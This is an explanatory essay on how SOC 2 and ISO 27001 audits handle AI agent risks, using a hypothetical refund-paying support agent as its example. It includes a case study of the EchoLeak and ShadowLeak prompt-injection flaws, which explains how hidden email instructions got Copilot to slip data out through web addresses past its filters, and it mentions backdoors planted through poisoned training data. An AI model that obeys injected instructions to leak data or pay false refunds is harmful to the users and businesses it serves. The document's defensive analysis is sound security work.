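# Security controls for AI products beyond SOC 2 and ISO 27001: adversarial inputs, model supply chains and agent permissions

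## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 check, and what an AI product adds

Companies that buy software usually want outside evidence that the supplier will keep their data safe. Many suppliers offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, or both. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether the supplier's controls meet a set of American criteria. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a password rule, a nightly backup, or a second signature on large payments. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the supplier manages information security as an international standard requires. The security executive Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, calls a SOC 2 report the baseline expectation for companies that sell online software to enterprises.

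Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 was written with AI products in mind. The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and the current edition of ISO 27001 came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Companies have since begun selling software that follows plain-language instructions, runs on models someone else trained, and takes actions such as sending emails or paying refunds. An attacker can target such a product through the text it reads, the components it is built from, or the permissions it has.

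### The SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of services that certified public accountants (CPAs) may offer. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the standards for the work, as its *System and Organization Controls* explains, but a CPA firm carries out each examination and signs the opinion. A document without that signed opinion is not a SOC 2 report. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" with a system description, a list of controls and a statement that it met them, but no auditor's opinion.

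Accountants came to security auditing through financial auditing. From 1992, a standard named SAS 70 let them report on a supplier's controls that might affect its customers' financial statements, and buyers gradually began to treat the reports as proof of security. SAS 70 had no criteria of its own. According to Zeltser, the supplier chose which controls to present, and the auditor examined only those. AICPA began to replace SAS 70 in 2010, and SOC 2 introduced a fixed set of Trust Services Criteria.

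AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sorts the SOC 2 criteria into five categories. Security concerns protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage. Availability concerns whether people can reach and use the system. Processing integrity means that processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised. Confidentiality covers any information whose disclosure the company must restrict, such as trade secrets, while privacy covers only personal information. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 criteria, of which 33 are common to every category. The Security category includes only those 33.

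The AICPA lets an auditor report on any SOC 2 category, alone or in combination. Some guides, including arc42's *SOC 2*, call Security mandatory, but the difference is small because the common criteria apply to every category. The categories a supplier leaves out can matter more. A report on Security alone includes no opinion on whether the system's processing was accurate, which a buyer might well want to know about software that pays out money.

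The supplier's management writes a large part of the report. It provides a description of what the service does, what it runs on and where the system's boundary lies. It also signs a written assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough for the supplier to keep its commitments. The auditor then gives an opinion on those claims. In a Type I report, the opinion covers the description and the design of the controls at a single date. In a Type II report, it also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months, and the auditor sets out the tests and their results. For example, if a supplier states that a manager approves every new user account, the auditor for a Type I report checks that the procedure exists and would work as designed. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks a sample of the accounts opened during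 the period for those approvals.

A SOC 2 auditor assesses a supplier partly against standards the supplier sets for itself. AICPA ties the examination's objectives to the supplier's system requirements and to the commitments it makes to customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements. If a supplier has promised nothing specific about manipulated emails, the auditor has little to measure on that point. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes two ways management can choose to treat other firms on which the service depends. The "inclusive" method includes the other firm's controls in the system description, and the "carve-out" method leaves them out. If another company hosts the model a product runs on, a carve-out could mean that the examination covers only the supplier's monitoring of that company, not the company's own controls.

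Under each criterion AICPA prints points of focus, characteristics that guide the auditor but are not themselves requirements. In 2022 AICPA revised the points of focus and left the criteria alone, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) told companies plainly that they need not meet every one. According to Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, the supplier and its auditor decide together whether the controls "materially" meet the criteria. (AICPA has now proposed an update of the criteria themselves, open for comment until 15 January 2027, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).)

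### The ISO 27001 certificate

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, jointly publish ISO 27001. According to BSI, the British standards body, an organisation that follows the standard may have an outside body audit and certify its compliance. A buyer then receives a short certificate that doesn't describe the auditor's tests.

The auditor certifies a management system, meaning the policies, duties, records and reviews an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) sets out the requirements in Clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation must meet all of them to claim conformity. The central requirement is risk assessment, which starts with the organisation deciding how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information,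 names an owner for each risk, estimates the consequences and realistic likelihood, and ranks the results. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change, so a company that adds an AI agent to an existing product has good reason to do it again.

Next the organisation decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs to do so. It may design these controls itself or take them from any source. It then compares them with Annex A, a list of 93 reference controls in the 2022 edition, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. The organisation records the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability, along with its reasons for including them, whether it has implemented them, and its reasons for excluding any Annex A controls. For example, a firm with no premises could exclude the control on physical entry and explain why. Finally,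 the risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

### A support agent that can pay refunds

A hypothetical company sells a customer-support agent to online shops. The agent reads emails and support tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds. The company pays a developer for access to a language model instead of training its own. It connects the model to each shop's systems with open-source packages, which are code that anyone may download and reuse.

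When a ticket arrives, the company's software combines its own instructions, the shop's refund policy and the customer's messages into one text. The model uses this text to produce either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function with arguments the model chooses, such as a lookup of order 4417. The software runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, whose next tool call may be a refund of 60 euros on that order. This loop makes the product an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers.

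The agent needs credentials for the order database and the payment service. Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a person, program or agent gets only the access its task needs. Here, that means the agent can read and refund one shop's orders but cannot change prices or export the customer list.

An adversarial input is designed to make an AI system behave in a way its operator does not intend. The best-known kind for language models is prompt injection, in which the model follows the input as an instruction. The injection is direct when attackers address the agent themselves, for instance by writing in a support ticket that the refund rules no longer apply to them. It is indirect when the instruction is in content that the model reads while working, such as a forwarded email, an attachment or a web page. A shop's staff may never look at that content, and its author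 doesn't need an account on the shop's systems.

The model supply chain is the data, model files, software packages and outside services from which a company builds an AI product. Our support company controls little of its supply chain. It uses the model as the developer delivers it and knows only roughly what data the model was trained on. Its software packages depend on other packages, many of them maintained by strangers.

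### Where the usual assumptions give way

Ordinary software security depends on keeping instructions separate from data. For decades, programmers have been able to send user input to a database as a value, separately from the program's own commands. If someone types a database command into the name field of a well-written web form, the database stores it without executing it. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the operator's refund policy and an attacker's email in one sequence of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, which makes it less likely to follow the email but doesn't rule that out.

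Older filters offer limited protection against prompt injection. They look for suspicious syntax and known attack signatures, but an injection can be an ordinary sentence, as a sponsored article in The Hacker News explains. The article partly argues for buying more security training, but its reasoning on this point is sound.

Supply chain controls assume that a buyer can inspect a component for defects, which may not hold for an AI model. A programmer can read a software package's source code, and a scanner can check its version against a public list of known flaws, though both methods miss some defects. A model file consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from these everything the model will do. Someone who tampered with the training data might leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, and tests that didn't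 use the phrase would miss it. The attacker may not need to break into any system, because the authorised training process takes in the corrupted data with the rest. If the support company reaches its model only over the internet, it can inspect even less, because it has no file to examine and can only send inputs and look at the answers. Code review and version scanning still work for its open-source packages, within their usual limits.

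Access control depends on people with valid accounts broadly doing what the account's owner intends. Organisations have grounds to expect this of their staff, because Annex A includes controls on background checks, employment terms, training and discipline, and a clerk who pays out false refunds can lose the job. The threat of dismissal does not deter an AI agent. If instructions injected through an email lead the support agent to refund goods that the customer has kept, the payment service receives a valid credential and a permitted request, and the log may show nothing unusual.

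Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from what they call action control, which governs its inferences, tools and actions at the moment of action. They present this as their own working vocabulary, but the distinction is useful here. Least privilege can limit the support agent's refunds to one shop's orders, say, or to small sums, but the agent still has to be able to issue refunds, so a person or program must judge whether each one is right.

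Fraudsters fool human staff too, and organisations split duties between people because they never trusted authorised employees completely. But an agent is more exposed, because anyone who can get a message into its inbox can try to instruct it as often as they like, and wording that works in one shop may well work in all the others. Access control limits the damage from prompt injection, even though it does not stop the model from following the attacker's text. The article in The Hacker News therefore goes too far when it comes close to calling access control useless against such attacks.

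### What a framework permits and what it requires

Both frameworks allow the support company to address these risks. ISO/IEC states that Annex A is not exhaustive, so the company can enter prompt injection in its risk assessment, add a control and list it in the Statement of Applicability. For SOC 2, it can promise customers to test the agent against injected emails every quarter, and the auditor can check whether the tests took place. Here, a framework permits a control if a company may adopt it and have an auditor examine it, but requires a test only if every company with that kind of product has to run it, whatever its own risk assessment concludes.

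Two suppliers of the same agent could both end up with an ISO 27001 certificate and a favourable SOC 2 opinion despite handling prompt injection differently. One might hire testers, record the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) and fix what the testers find. The other might record prompt injection as unlikely, have a manager accept the risk, and test nothing.

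A careless supplier may be challenged. ISO 27001 requires a realistic estimate of likelihood and valid results, so an auditor who knows the attacks on AI products may reject a rating of "unlikely". But little in the text would alert an auditor who does not know them. Open Security Architecture's short titles for the 61 SOC 2 criteria do not mention AI. The Annex A control on the technology supply chain requires an organisation to define and implement processes for managing the risk, but lets it choose which ones.

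Wording of this kind is defensible because ISO/IEC intended the standard for organisations of every type and size. A list of attacks that suited a maker of AI agents would be mostly irrelevant to a law office and soon out of date for the maker as well. A company can also add a new threat to its risk assessment without waiting for a new edition. But buyers cannot tell from the certificate alone which of the two suppliers they are dealing with. To find out, they would have to ask for the Statement of Applicability and the test results behind it, or read the auditor's description of each test in a Type II report.

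## SOC 2 and ISO 27001 read against AI risks, and the proposed SOC 2 revision

A supplier's freedom depends on the wording of individual clauses. AICPA groups the criteria common to every SOC 2 category under nine headings, CC1 to CC9. CC3 covers risk assessment, CC6 access, CC7 monitoring and incidents, CC8 changes, and CC9 business disruption and outside suppliers. The processing integrity criteria have codes beginning with PI, and an auditor applies them only if the supplier has chosen that category. In Annex A of ISO 27001, organisational controls have numbers beginning with 5 and technological controls have numbers beginning with 8.

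The table below lists the clauses most relevant to adversarial inputs, the model supply chain and agent permissions. The last column gives ordinary evidence that could satisfy each clause's wording even if nobody had tested the AI part of the product. These entries are based on an interpretation of the text rather than on real audits, and a careful auditor may well ask for more.

| Clause | What the company must do | AI risk it could cover | What an auditor could accept without an AI-specific test |
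|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 CC3.2, CC3.4 | Identify and analyse risks to its objectives, and assess changes that could significantly affect its controls | All three | A yearly risk register with one general entry for AI |
| SOC 2 CC6.1, CC6.3 | Protect information with access controls, and grant access by role or system design, considering least privilege and separation of duties | Agent permissions | A list of the agent's credentials and a manager's quarterly review of it |
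| SOC 2 CC6.8 | Prevent, or detect and act on, unauthorised or malicious software | Model supply chain | Malware scans of servers and staff laptops |
| SOC 2 CC7.1, CC7.2 | Look for newly discovered vulnerabilities and risky configuration changes, and monitor systems for anomalies | Adversarial inputs, model supply chain | Scans of servers and packages, and alerts for failed logins |
| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Authorise, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | Adversarial inputs, model supply chain | Tickets showing that someone tested and approved each code release |
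| SOC 2 CC9.2 | Assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners | Model supply chain | The model provider's own SOC 2 report and a note of who reviewed it |
| SOC 2 PI1.2 to PI1.4 | Control inputs, processing and outputs so that results are complete, accurate and timely | Adversarial inputs, agent permissions | Checks that the order exists and the refund does not exceed its price |
| ISO 27001 A.5.15, A.5.18, A.8.2 | Set access rules, grant and review access rights, and restrict privileged access | Agent permissions | An access policy and records of reviews |
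| ISO 27001 A.5.19 to A.5.22 | Manage risks from suppliers' products and services, agree security requirements, and monitor changes | Model supply chain | A supplier questionnaire, a contract and a yearly review |
| ISO 27001 A.8.8 | Obtain information about technical vulnerabilities, evaluate its exposure and take suitable measures | Adversarial inputs, model supply chain | A subscription to vulnerability alerts and a patching record |
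| ISO 27001 A.8.25, A.8.26, A.8.29 | Apply rules for secure development, set security requirements for applications, and carry out security testing during development | Adversarial inputs | Coding rules, code reviews and a standard test of the web application |
| ISO 27001 A.8.32 | Put changes to information systems through change management | Model supply chain | Change tickets with the right approvals |

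### Where the wording fits an AI agent, and where it doesn't

The access clauses fit fairly well. CC6.3 names least privilege, so an auditor can compare the support agent's credentials with its tasks and object if the agent can export the customer list. But the criterion only requires the company to consider least privilege and separation of duties. The company might consider having a person approve every refund above 100 euros, decide that this would slow the service too much, and arguably still meet the criterion.

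An access review can also miss dangerous combinations, because the reviewer usually considers permissions one at a time. A support agent needs to read customers' emails and issue refunds, but together these permissions let anyone who can write to the agent try to reach the payment service through it.

The vulnerability clauses fit AI risks less well. Companies usually meet CC7.1 and A.8.8 with scanners that compare software versions with public lists of known flaws. Most entries on those lists concern a defect in a particular product, which the maker can often patch. Prompt injection exploits the way language models generally read text, so every component could pass the scan while the agent remained easy to manipulate. CC6.8 raises a similar difficulty because a model with a backdoor may contain no malicious program, so an auditor could reasonably decide either way whether it counts as "malicious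 software".

For CC8.1, a lot depends on what the company counts as a change. The auditor normally picks a sample from a list of changes that the company supplies. Edits to the agent's instructions will be on that list if programmers keep the instructions with the rest of the code, but may not be if a product manager makes the edits through a settings page. Changing even one sentence could alter which refunds the agent pays. The model provider can also update the model without the update appearing in the company's change records, unless the company has arranged to use a fixed version.

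The supplier clauses have drawn more direct criticism. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) checks five frameworks, including ISO 27001, against ten causes of governance failure in government bodies. It argues that the ISO 27001 supplier controls suit software purchases but leave gaps when an organisation sends live requests to a model on someone else's servers. This seems to overstate the gap in scope, because A.5.19 covers suppliers' services as well as their products. The weakness is in the evidence a customer can get about a hosted model. A company can test a software package before installing it and then keep that version, but with a hosted model it often has little more than the provider's documents. If the main document is a SOC 2 report, the same questions about scope and testing apply to the provider's report.

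Salahuddin and colleagues also point out that AI tools that staff use through consumer websites don't appear on ordinary asset registers. An employee of the support company who pastes a shop's complaints into a public chatbot has in effect taken on a supplier that nobody assessed. Their comparison is conceptual and limited to the public sector. They plan to test it with interviews and case studies.

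Checks under SOC 2's processing integrity category, which seems the most relevant to an agent that pays out money, can miss a refund caused by a hidden instruction in an email. The email can pass an input check because it is a complete and accurate copy of what the sender wrote. The refund may also match a real order and arrive on time. An auditor would find the error only by asking whether the customer was entitled to the money, and the company would first have to define entitlement precisely enough to check.

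The accounting firm Baker Tilly interprets processing integrity more broadly, saying that for an AI system it can include testing models for accuracy, bias and error rates before release, allowing only approved training data, and recording every retraining. A company that did all this would know much more about its agent's ordinary mistakes, but it might still know little about how the agent responds to deliberate attacks, because error rates on normal tickets don't predict how often attacks succeed.

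### Does a risk-based framework already cover AI?

An experienced auditor might object that these clauses aren't meant to name particular attacks. Both frameworks start from risk, so a company that sells an AI agent must deal with its AI risks as it does any others. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) leans toward this view. It says that AI systems have authentication, user access controls and infrastructure like other systems, and that auditors can apply the same principles to them. The auditing firm's staff would learn how the application works and handles data, assess the risk, plan the audit around it and gather enough evidence for an opinion.

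The objection is right about the supplier's duties. CC3.4 requires a supplier to assess changes that could significantly affect its controls, and giving software the power to pay refunds is surely such a change. The risk assessment in ISO 27001 has the same effect. A supplier whose risk assessment omits the agent can't excuse the omission by pointing out that no clause mentions agents. An auditor who understands the product has the authority to call the omission a failure.

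But a duty to assess a risk doesn't determine how anyone tests the resulting control. The two suppliers of the same support agent could both obtain Type II reports. The careful supplier's control requires outside testers to send the agent 500 manipulated emails every quarter. The other supplier's control requires specialists to try to break into the web application once a year. In each case the auditor would inspect the testers' reports, confirm that the tests took place and record no exceptions, so the two opinions would read almost identically.

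If the more careful supplier's control requires only that testers attack the agent and report what they find, the control can work perfectly even if 20 percent of the attacks succeed. The auditor only had to confirm that the testing happened. For the auditor's opinion to mean more, the control would need a pass mark, such as a rule against releasing a version that fails more than a stated share of the tests.

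The frameworks leave similar gaps in ordinary security. No SOC 2 criterion requires a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission, and the AICPA mentions such tests only in a point of focus. But buyers and auditors commonly expect one, along with regular scans and timely patching. Over the years, custom has filled in much of what the criteria leave open, so two reports on conventional software often rest on roughly comparable work.

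AI agents do not yet have a settled custom of this kind, and for me that is where the objection breaks down.

Baker Tilly sorts AI risks into privacy and data protection, bias and fairness, and governance and compliance. It mentions corrupt training data but not prompt injection, which Schellman also omits. These are short articles for clients, and the firms' working papers may cover much more. Still, a supplier that based its risk assessment on these articles could leave out prompt injection, the best-known attack on its product.

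### Evidence that auditors request on their own initiative

Some auditors have started asking for evidence that isn't named in any SOC 2 criterion, according to an August 2026 note from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. They request model lineage, logs of prompts and tool calls, and assessments of the model provider. The note warrants some caution because the CSA promotes its own AI assurance scheme, and its list of requests seems to rely on SOC2Auditors, a website about SOC 2 audits.

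SOC2Auditors tells AI companies to produce evidence for the whole life of a model, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. It also warns that a company will have a gap in its audit if it fails to tie a risk such as data poisoning (the corruption of training data) to a specific control. That warning overstates the current criteria, since a company could assess the risk, find it small and accept it.

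The accounting firms offer better support for the CSA's account, though they have a commercial interest in audits. Baker Tilly recommends traceable records of data flows, model changes and interactions with the AI system, and places outside datasets and model services under the existing criteria for third parties. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training webcast, lists AI governance, data quality, model reliability and security among the matters for a SOC examination. Neither firm gives figures on how often auditors ask for such evidence.

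Model lineage is the record of where a model came from and what has happened to it since. For the support company, it would include the provider, the exact version, the date of each version change and the tests run beforehand. A company that trains its own models would add the datasets and the names of the people who approved them. If a dataset later turns out to be corrupt, the company can work out which releases used it. The support company's record will be less complete, because the provider may not disclose what it trained the model on.

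Logs of prompts and tool calls record what the agent read, which function it then requested and with what arguments. The payment service's log would show only a valid refund on order 4417, whereas the agent's log would also show the email that came just before it. An auditor could choose 25 refunds and trace each to its ticket. But these logs hold customers' messages, so the company has to restrict access to them and delete them on time. They also help mainly after the money has gone, unless a person or program reviews them as the agent works.

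A review of the model provider covers questions that a standard supplier questionnaire may miss. The company needs to know whether the provider keeps the shops' messages or trains on them, and how much notice it gives before changing or withdrawing a model. It also needs a promise that the provider will report security incidents. An auditor can check the answers against the contract.

All of this is useful, but it is record-keeping. The support company could provide a complete lineage, full logs and a thorough provider review for an agent that still follows instructions in malicious emails. Whether the auditor also asks for attack tests depends on what that auditor knows. KPMG includes the audit team's competence among its AI topics, which is a fair concern even without the wider complaints about the quality of SOC 2 audits.

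### The AICPA's proposals of October and November 2026

The CSA's August note found no AICPA proposal on AI, but in October the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria for public comment. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft merges overlapping criteria, removes some that are no longer needed and adds requirements in areas that need more attention. It also adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decisions.

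The proposed revision would add "prompt manipulation" to the text that auditors work from, which would be a real change for adversarial inputs. It covers the model supply chain only in part, through data poisoning and training data. Agent permissions get the least coverage in Umesh's summary, where the closest topic is automated decision-making. That phrase could equally describe a program that scores loan applications or an agent with access to a payment service. The full draft may cover tools and credentials in more detail than a short news article does.

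The draft's AI topics are points of focus, so a supplier would not have to meet each one. Umesh does not link the draft's new requirements to AI. If the AICPA adopts the draft in this form, a supplier could satisfy the relevant criterion without testing its own agent with attacks, as long as its auditor accepted the other controls as sufficient.

Points of focus can still influence audits considerably. After the 2022 revision, Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* told clients that the revised points of focus brought "new control requirements", among them accurate data-flow diagrams, a full hardware inventory and a rule that nobody approves their own changes. Strictly speaking, the AICPA had added no requirements, but a client that took the advice would have drawn the diagrams anyway. Prompt manipulation could enter auditors' checklists the same way,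 and a supplier with no answer on the subject would at least face awkward questions. The depth of testing would still vary between auditors.

Umesh reports that if the AICPA approves the revision after the comment period, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and that suppliers may adopt them earlier. A supplier that waits for the deadline and then has an auditor examine a full year of operation might not give buyers a report on the new criteria until early 2029. Once the criteria are final, a buyer who wants the AI topics included sooner can ask the supplier to adopt them early.

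In November the AICPA opened a second consultation, on proposed updates to the SOC 2 description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria govern what management must disclose about its system, including the services, the main commitments to customers, the software and data, and significant changes during the period. O'Bannon's summary of the proposal does not mention AI or give an effective date.

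The description could matter as much to a buyer as the tests do. At present, the support company might write only that its software uses "a third-party language model". A buyer would learn far more if the company named the provider, listed the functions the agent can call and stated which refunds a person must approve. The auditor would then have to consider whether those statements were accurate, even without running any attacks.

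Two other 2026 AICPA projects are easy to confuse with these consultations. *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a February proposal on how accountants carry out many kinds of examinations. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* suggests that the proposal could lead auditors to examine the reliability of evidence more closely, but notes that it leaves the Trust Services Criteria unchanged. The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in offering a separate certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

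### ISO's separate standard for AI

In 2024, ISO and IEC amended ISO 27001 to require organisations to consider climate change when they set up their management systems. They had published a separate standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It is unclear whether they will also amend ISO 27001 for AI.

An organisation certified to ISO 42001 runs a management system for developing or using AI responsibly, with its own risk assessment and annex of reference controls. Unlike ISO 27001, the standard explicitly covers AI. Each organisation still chooses its controls based on its own assessment, so two certified suppliers could test their agents very differently. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* recommends ISO certification as a complement to SOC reports, but a buyer can't assume that one fills the gaps in the other. Baker Tilly notes that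 the AICPA has not formally incorporated ISO 42001 into SOC 2. A SOC 2 auditor has no duty to check a supplier against it.

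## EchoLeak: hidden instructions in an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, received an ISO 42001 certificate in March 2025. Two months earlier, researchers at the start-up Aim Security had told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by emailing an employee. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak. The case is useful because Microsoft already had access control, encryption and a filter against prompt injection.

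### Discovery, severity and repair

Aim's team had spent about three months working out how Copilot works internally, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found related problems. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, dates the completed repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the process took five months in all, which he considered very long for such a repair. He attributed part of the delay to the novelty of the problem, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

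The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high) (GCVE, 2025). Both ratings assume an easy attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the victim, and that could expose a lot of confidential data. Only Microsoft judged that the damage could also spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

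Customers could hardly have found EchoLeak with the scanners that companies use to meet SOC 2's CC7.1, because the public entry appeared only after the fix and gives no version number for a scanner to check. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft published its advisory purely for transparency. The discoverers knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Their own account is Ravia's (2025) *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

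No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation three days after publication. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the servers, but outsiders can't easily check its statement, and employees would have seen few signs of an attack.

### From an email to a leak

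Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for material relevant to a question and passes it to a language model along with the question. It can search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send text to that mailbox, so the attacker needed no access to Copilot.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how a project is going. Copilot finds two internal reports, a chat and the attacker's email, and the model receives all four as one text. The model follows the instructions in the email, picks out sensitive details from the reports and puts them in a web address in its answer. When the employee's program displays the answer, it automatically requests content from that address, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

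Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to follow a link or open an attachment. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but the researchers had written the email to seem relevant to many ordinary questions.

The attack could reach anything in the model's context, which according to Ravia meant the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance such as user names. That is less than everything the employee could open, but it could still include sensitive information if the conversation was about salaries or a planned takeover.

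EchoLeak was less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which data leaked when someone clicked a link. Aim's researchers made the attack work without a click, in a product that thousands of businesses used.

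### Why the usual controls did not stop it

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot shows employees only the organisational data they have permission to view. EchoLeak didn't break that rule, because the employee had permission to read the reports and Copilot read them on the employee's behalf. The attacker had no permissions but could use the employee's, without stealing a password or token, by writing text that Copilot would read. Ravia compares this to an old problem in operating systems, where a program with few privileges gets a more privileged one to fetch things for it.

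Encryption did not help either. A July 2025 Microsoft training page describes encryption in storage and in transit, which protects data from people who steal the disks or intercept the data. But the system has to decrypt a report before the model can summarise it, and the data left in an answer that Copilot had composed from the decrypted text.

Input validation was the control closest to the problem. By July 2024 Microsoft listed blocking prompt injections among Copilot's protections, and it had a classifier, a program trained to recognise them. The researchers' email read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to a person, and the classifier did not block it. Ravia notes that there are few good examples of real injections for training such classifiers.

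Two further controls were meant to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. The web page could load content only from a list of approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from elsewhere on request. Both were fairly conventional bugs, of a kind that security testers have looked for in websites for years. Copilot also normally names its sources, which might have revealed the email, but the attacker could instruct it to leave that email out.

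Reddy and Gujral conclude that only several layers of defence can contain such attacks, though their comparison of eight measures suggests that some layers matter more than others. They expect strict limits on outgoing requests to stop the automatic leak, but say that separating trusted from untrusted text is insufficient by itself. The comparison is theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack, and elsewhere they say that such a separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Still, the emphasis on outgoing requests seems right, because a misled model with no way to send data out can still give a bad answer but can't send the reports to a stranger.

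Limits in the user's browser apply only to requests the browser makes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, put them in a web address and visit it. The request came from the service's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers and network could have missed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the fix followed in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

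### What Copilot's certificates covered

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the certificate on 25 March, when Microsoft knew about EchoLeak but had not yet fixed it. The audit could still have been sound, because Mastermind, the accredited body that issued the certificate, was assessing how Microsoft manages its AI systems. A company can have a good process for handling vulnerability reports while a reported flaw remains unfixed. But a buyer who took the certificate as evidence that Copilot could resist a malicious email would have been wrong.

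The SOC 2 position in June 2025 is less clear. In *Staying Ahead of Compliance*, a post on Microsoft's blog that August, georgerozo (2025) said that SOC 2 Type I audits included Copilot and that the company planned Type II coverage for 2026. The post does not give the dates that the Type I opinions cover. Microsoft also commissions a Type II examination of Office 365 every year, but given the plan for 2026, a customer could not assume that the auditor had tested Copilot's controls over a period of time.

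Microsoft 365 has an ISO 27001 certificate. The auditor's *Microsoft365 ISO Report* refers readers to Microsoft's product terms for the list of covered services, and an undated answer on Microsoft's website lists ISO 27001 among Copilot's certifications. Neither source shows that the certificate covered Copilot while EchoLeak was unpatched.

A mandatory attack test might not have found the flaw, since it took specialists about three months. Testers doing a short commercial test could have sent Copilot a few hundred known injections, seen the classifier catch most of them, and missed the route that EchoLeak used. An auditor might have learned more by asking for a list of every way that outsiders' text could reach the model and every way that its output could trigger an outbound request.

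Microsoft later passed another ISO 42001 audit of Copilot with no non-conformities, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. In 2026 it disclosed another Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which again needed no action from customers. The title alone doesn't establish that the cause was prompt injection, as it was in EchoLeak.

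### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers cannot yet reliably keep a model from following instructions in untrusted text, but they can restrict what a misled model is able to do. Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three capabilities in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker who can get text into a system with all three may be able to steal the data.

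Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) made this warning into a design rule in October. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- have access to sensitive systems or private data
- change state or communicate externally

A new session begins with an empty context, so text from the previous session can no longer influence the model. If a task needs all three in the same session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously, and a person must approve its actions or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

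Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file, booking a flight or paying a refund. Willison's version covers only stolen data. Adding state changes is essential for an agent with access to money, because a false refund does damage even if no private information leaves the company.

Copilot shows how a developer applying the rule could miss one of the three properties. Copilot read outsiders' emails and private files but could not send email by itself, so its designers might reasonably have counted only two. The third, a way to send data out, came from how a program displayed Copilot's answer. Following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically", as Meta says it does, only if the developer has found every outgoing channel, including ones that nobody thinks of as a tool.

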